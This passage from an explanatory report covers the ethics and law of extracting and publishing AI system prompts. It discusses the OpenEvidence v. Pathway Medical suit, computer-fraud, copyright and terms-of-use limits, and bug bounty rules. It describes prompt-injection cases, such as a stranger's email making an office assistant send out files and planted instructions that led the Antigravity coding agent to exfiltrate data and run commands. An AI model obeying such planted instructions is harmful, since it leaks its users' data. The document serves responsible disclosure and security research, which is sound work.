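|---|---|---|
| A tool name | The assistant has a tool called `fetch_page` | A hint about what it can do |
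| The whole prompt | All five tool definitions and the company's instructions | A fuller picture of its tools and rules |
| A flaw | The assistant opens any address without approval, so a stranger's email could make it send out files | A specific weakness to try |
| A working method | The text of an email that makes it do so | Something to copy and send |

The name of one tool rarely justifies keeping a finding secret, though it could for an internal assistant if the name reveals a confidential project or a system unknown to outsiders. A whole prompt contains more, but a public product's prompt is often already in a collection. The flaw and the email are more dangerous because they show how the tools can be used to cause harm.

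"Method" can also mean either a way to get a product to reveal its hidden text or an attack that might take a customer's files. *Just Ask* released an extraction method, and Rehberger withheld parts of an attack method. Treating the two as equally dangerous would be unfair, although an attacker could use extraction to prepare for an attack.

A few limits are widely accepted, at least in principle. Researchers should remove private data and working passwords before publishing, and should not break into accounts or systems to get a prompt. They should tell the vendor about an exploitable flaw and allow time for a fix. Even *Just Ask*, which released the most, appeals to coordinated disclosure. Most people would probably also agree that a recovered prompt should come with its date, source and a note of any edits, though the public collections often lack this information.

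People agree less about publishing a prompt that reveals no particular flaw. Volunteers generally post such prompts without asking the vendor, and xAI almost invited them to in its early policy. A company that regards its prompt as confidential would object. This is partly the same disagreement as whether exposure is itself a vulnerability, and vendors' bug bounty rules differ on that question.

Researchers also disagree about how long to wait for a vendor that doesn't answer. Rehberger gave Cognition more than 120 days but published his Manus findings after about three months. A fixed deadline stops a vendor from delaying a warning indefinitely, but it can expire before a careful company has finished a difficult fix. In that case, a researcher can still publish what users need to know. For the office assistant, the researcher could warn users not to connect it to an inbox that receives mail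 from strangers, and publish the text of the malicious email later.

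## What do law, terms of use and bug bounty rules allow?

A researcher deciding what to publish also has to consider whether the extraction was lawful. Vendors that object to extraction have to rely on older laws about trade secrets, computer intrusion and copyright, and on their own terms of use. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, sued a competitor in 2025 on all of these grounds.

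### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed on 26 February, accuses the Canadian company Pathway Medical and its co-founder Louis Mullie of trying to steal its system prompt. According to the complaint, Mullie registered in September 2024 with the professional identification number of someone in Florida. That November he allegedly sent dozens of messages, many combining a medical question with a request for the chatbot's instructions. OpenEvidence demanded in December that Pathway stop, and says Pathway then used the service again.

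Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which OpenEvidence's chatbot never revealed the prompt and kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Mullie, a doctor licensed in Canada, had no American number to enter and registered under his own name and email address. The brief also states that OpenEvidence's technical lead had signed up for Pathway's product by posing as a doctor.

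The main claims required OpenEvidence to prove quite different things:

| Claim | What OpenEvidence had to show | Pathway's main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The prompt was a protected secret, and Pathway improperly acquired, disclosed or used it | OpenEvidence never identified the secret, and Pathway never got it |
| Computer fraud | Pathway obtained information through unauthorised access | The site was public, and Pathway obtained nothing |
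| Breach of contract | Pathway broke a binding agreement and caused harm | The terms of use weren't binding, and there was no harm |
| Circumvention | Pathway bypassed a technical measure controlling access to a copyrighted work | Typing questions into a chatbot bypasses nothing |

A fifth claim, for unfair competition, was under Massachusetts law.

OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint on 21 August 2025, according to the legal news site JD Supra. By then Doximity, another medical technology company that OpenEvidence was suing, had agreed to buy Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case that October. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity.

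That second case has also ended. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported a settlement on 20 October 2026. OpenEvidence had settled a third suit over similar allegations a year earlier (*OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). A settlement binds only the parties, so other vendors and researchers can't learn from it which side was right. The arguments are still useful because the next vendor to sue will probably make similar ones.

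### Can text that users can obtain be a trade secret?

The lawyers and professors interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) were most interested in the trade secret claim. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

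To protect its prompt, OpenEvidence limited access to a handful of employees and had all staff sign confidentiality agreements. It also trained its model to resist extraction and prohibited extraction in its terms of use.

Evidence for one part of the claim can weaken another. If the chatbot refused every request, as Pathway says, the precautions worked, but Pathway acquired nothing. If the chatbot had printed its prompt for anyone who asked, OpenEvidence could have proved that Pathway acquired it but would have struggled to show that the text was hard to obtain. In its complaint, OpenEvidence mostly describes attempts, and alleges only "on information and belief" that Pathway got some or all of the prompt.

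A vendor could try to get around this problem by arguing that extraction, however easy, is an improper means. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide with a Massachusetts chapter by lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, says courts might agree, especially where extraction breaks the terms of use. They might instead treat extraction as reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it), which trade secret law generally allows.

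OpenEvidence compared testing a rival's chatbot to tasting the rival's soda, and extraction to sneaking into the rival's premises for the recipe. The break-in comparison fits the alleged use of a false identity better than it fits extraction, because someone with a legitimate account who asks the chatbot for its instructions hasn't entered anywhere the company closed to them.

Pathway also objected that OpenEvidence had never specified its secret. OpenEvidence called the system prompt a "blueprint" and part of the "brain" of the product in its complaint, but hadn't shown the text to the court, even under seal. Courts expect a company to separate what it can protect from what it can't. This could be difficult for the maker of a coding agent such as RooCode, whose prompt shares much of its wording with Cline's.

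OpenEvidence would also have needed the real text to prove that Pathway had copied it, because a model can produce a weak paraphrase without disclosing any secret.

The argument for secrecy is even weaker when the prompt is in a program on the user's computer. The Weil lawyers note that a company can sell a finished program and still keep its source code secret, partly because the code is hard to recover from the program. But Claude Code's prompts are easy to recover, as Piebald's archive shows.

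### Can asking a question be unauthorised access?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation and people who go beyond the access they have. Pathway Medical argued that courts should interpret the Act narrowly because it carries criminal penalties.

Recent decisions give a researcher some support. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, despite his improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), a federal appeals court in California reasoned that a website open to everyone has no access limits for a visitor to break. On that reasoning, someone who asks a public chatbot about its instructions is using access that the company gave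 them.

OpenEvidence's site was only partly public. People without an account could ask two questions a week, and a less capable model answered them. Verified health professionals had unlimited use of the best model. Pathway argued that Mullie could have typed the same messages without an account, but at two questions a week, even 24 messages would have taken 12 weeks. A court could therefore have seen the identification number as a real barrier.

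The demand to stop may have mattered even more. Pathway cited Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which the same appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. But the court also held Power liable for continuing after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. A researcher who keeps testing after receiving such a letter, even with a new account, is in a much weaker position. Neither appeals court decision was binding in Massachusetts.

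The Act also requires some harm. OpenEvidence claimed to have spent well over $5,000, the usual minimum for a civil suit, on investigating and blocking Pathway's accounts. Pathway replied that the law covers damage to computers and data, and that a few chats had damaged nothing. Pathway's position has some support in Van Buren, where the Supreme Court stressed technological harm. OpenEvidence's position has some support in the Act's definition of loss, which includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence.

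The same reasoning can apply to the open tool servers described earlier, because requesting the tool list of a server with no login resembles visiting a public web page. Calling one of its tools to download customer records is legally riskier, because a court might not accept that the owner meant to make those records public, and privacy law may also apply.

### When terms of use are binding

Terms of use are probably the most immediate limit for a researcher, because a company can close an account without going to court. To win damages, it has to show that the user agreed to the terms.

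According to Pathway Medical, Massachusetts law doesn't bind people to website terms they never accepted. OpenEvidence's terms claimed to cover anyone who used the service, registered or not. That claim might fail against an anonymous visitor, but Mullie had an account, and OpenEvidence says he expressly agreed to the terms when he registered. The terms prohibited impersonation and attempts to bypass technical protections.

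Pathway argued that even if Mullie broke the terms, OpenEvidence suffered no harm from a conversation that revealed nothing. A security researcher could make the same argument after an unsuccessful test, but it would be harder to make after publishing the full prompt.

Terms can also support a trade secret claim, but only if they are precise. The Weil lawyers cite a 2024 case, Analog Technologies v. Analog Devices, in which the claim failed because the parties' agreement no longer limited how the defendant could use the information. A vendor whose terms prohibit extraction but don't limit how the extracted information is used or shared could have a similar problem.

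### Copyright and takedown demands

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts or methods it describes. A long system prompt written by people is probably original enough to qualify. US copyright requires a human author, so any passages written by a model may have no protection.

Copyright does not stop a researcher from reporting that Devin has a tool for exposing ports, because that is a fact. Publishing Devin's whole prompt also copies its wording. The researcher could argue that this is fair use, a defence that depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A short quotation in a security report has a much better chance of qualifying than a complete copy posted without comment.

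A vendor can get a prompt taken offline without winning that argument. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the copyright owner can send a takedown notice to the website hosting the text. The website normally removes the text to avoid liability. If the person who posted it objects, the website can restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued. This process favours the vendor at first, because the text is removed before anyone has decided whether the posting was lawful.

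Section 1201 of the same law covers access rather than copying. It prohibits bypassing technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. Congress added it in 1998 to give copyright owners more protection in the digital environment, according to the Library of Congress's 2024 rule.

OpenEvidence argued that Pathway had circumvented its access controls. Pathway had allegedly used someone else's identification number, but it cited rulings that entering a valid username and password isn't circumvention, even when the person has no permission to use them. It also relied on a report that the Copyright Office had published the previous October.

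### The exemption that researchers didn't get

Every three years, the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from Section 1201. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss requested one for research into bias in generative AI, including the right to share findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office must consult NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which supported enabling research into whether AI systems are trustworthy.

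Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed her recommendation. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, her main reason was that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

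Researchers failed to get an exemption from Section 1201 partly because they didn't need one for adversarial prompting. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concludes that the section does not prevent research that uses this technique to try to get past a model's safeguards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes this reasoning. The Center supported the exemption and still wants greater legal clarity for red teaming (testing a system by attacking it).

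Pathway treated the finding as strong support, and it is, but a court could still disagree with the Copyright Office. The finding also covers only Section 1201, not whether prompting breaks a contract or whether publishing the result infringes copyright.

In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every existing Section 1201 exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs further review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, lists the existing exemption for good-faith security research as due for renewal. The Office has grouped requests for new exemptions into ten classes, and supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

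The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts a duty on manufacturers instead. According to the same newsletter, their reporting obligations were due to begin on 11 September 2026, including an early warning within 24 hours when someone is actively exploiting a flaw. The deadline could make companies respond faster to a serious attack, but it doesn't give researchers permission to test a product.

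### What prosecutors have promised

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws in order to extort money doesn't qualify.

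Someone who recovers a tool list to find out whether an assistant could leak its users' files fits this description well. Someone who extracts a prompt out of curiosity, or to learn whether a chatbot is politically biased, may not be investigating a security flaw, and a competitor looking for ideas clearly isn't.

The policy also doesn't affect most of the risks in the OpenEvidence case. It guides federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. Companies can still sue, and state prosecutors can still bring charges under state law.

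### When a leaked prompt counts as a bug

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The bounty rules usually state which kinds of testing the company permits, so they matter even to a researcher who doesn't want the money.

Early AI bug bounty programmes differed on whether a leaked prompt was worth reporting. Microsoft's bounty for Bing's AI features, which opened in October 2023, covered revealing the chatbot's internal prompts. Liu had revealed them eight months earlier without payment. Google's criteria, also from October 2023, accepted an extracted prompt only if it contained sensitive information. OpenAI's bounty, which began in April 2023, excluded problems with a model's prompts and responses unless they had a further, verifiable effect on the security of one of its services. Anthropic has since published the core prompts of its chat apps,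 so there is no longer a reason to report a leak of those prompts. Companies revise these rules often, so a researcher should read the current version before testing.

Google's and OpenAI's approach matches the view that exposure is serious mainly when it leads to something worse. Under this approach, copying the office assistant's list of five tools would earn no reward. A researcher would have a much stronger report if they showed that a stranger's email could make the assistant send out a private document.

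A company may not pay a reward for a demonstrated flaw it already knows about. Google released Antigravity, a coding agent, in November 2025. Within days, researchers including Rehberger reported that planted instructions could make it send out a user's data or run commands on the user's computer. Google publicly listed both kinds of problem as known issues, so further reports of them were not eligible for a reward.

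A company can reasonably refuse to pay repeatedly for the same discovery. But a weakness listed as "known" may still be unfixed, and a developer who installs a coding agent is unlikely to look for warnings on a page written for bug hunters. Once a vendor has described a weakness in public, a researcher has little reason to hide its existence from users, but still has good reason to withhold the working attack text until a fix is available.

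### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two such promises, one to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and another to protect them from losing their accounts. The second promise addresses the problem Perlmutter identified, because a researcher without an account can't test a closed product even if the law allows it.

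OpenAI and some other companies have offered legal protection to people who follow their vulnerability reporting rules. This protection covers ordinary security research better than it covers extraction. If the rules exclude a model's prompts and responses, it may not apply to a researcher who recovers a tool list but finds no further flaw. Researchers often can't know whether a tool list will lead to a flaw until they have read it, so a useful safe harbour would cover extraction whether or not it leads to one.

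A company can waive only its own right to sue. If an assistant is built on another company's model and connects to a third company's tool server, permission from the assistant's maker doesn't cover tests of the other two companies' systems. It also doesn't allow the researcher to publish a customer's private data found in the hidden context.
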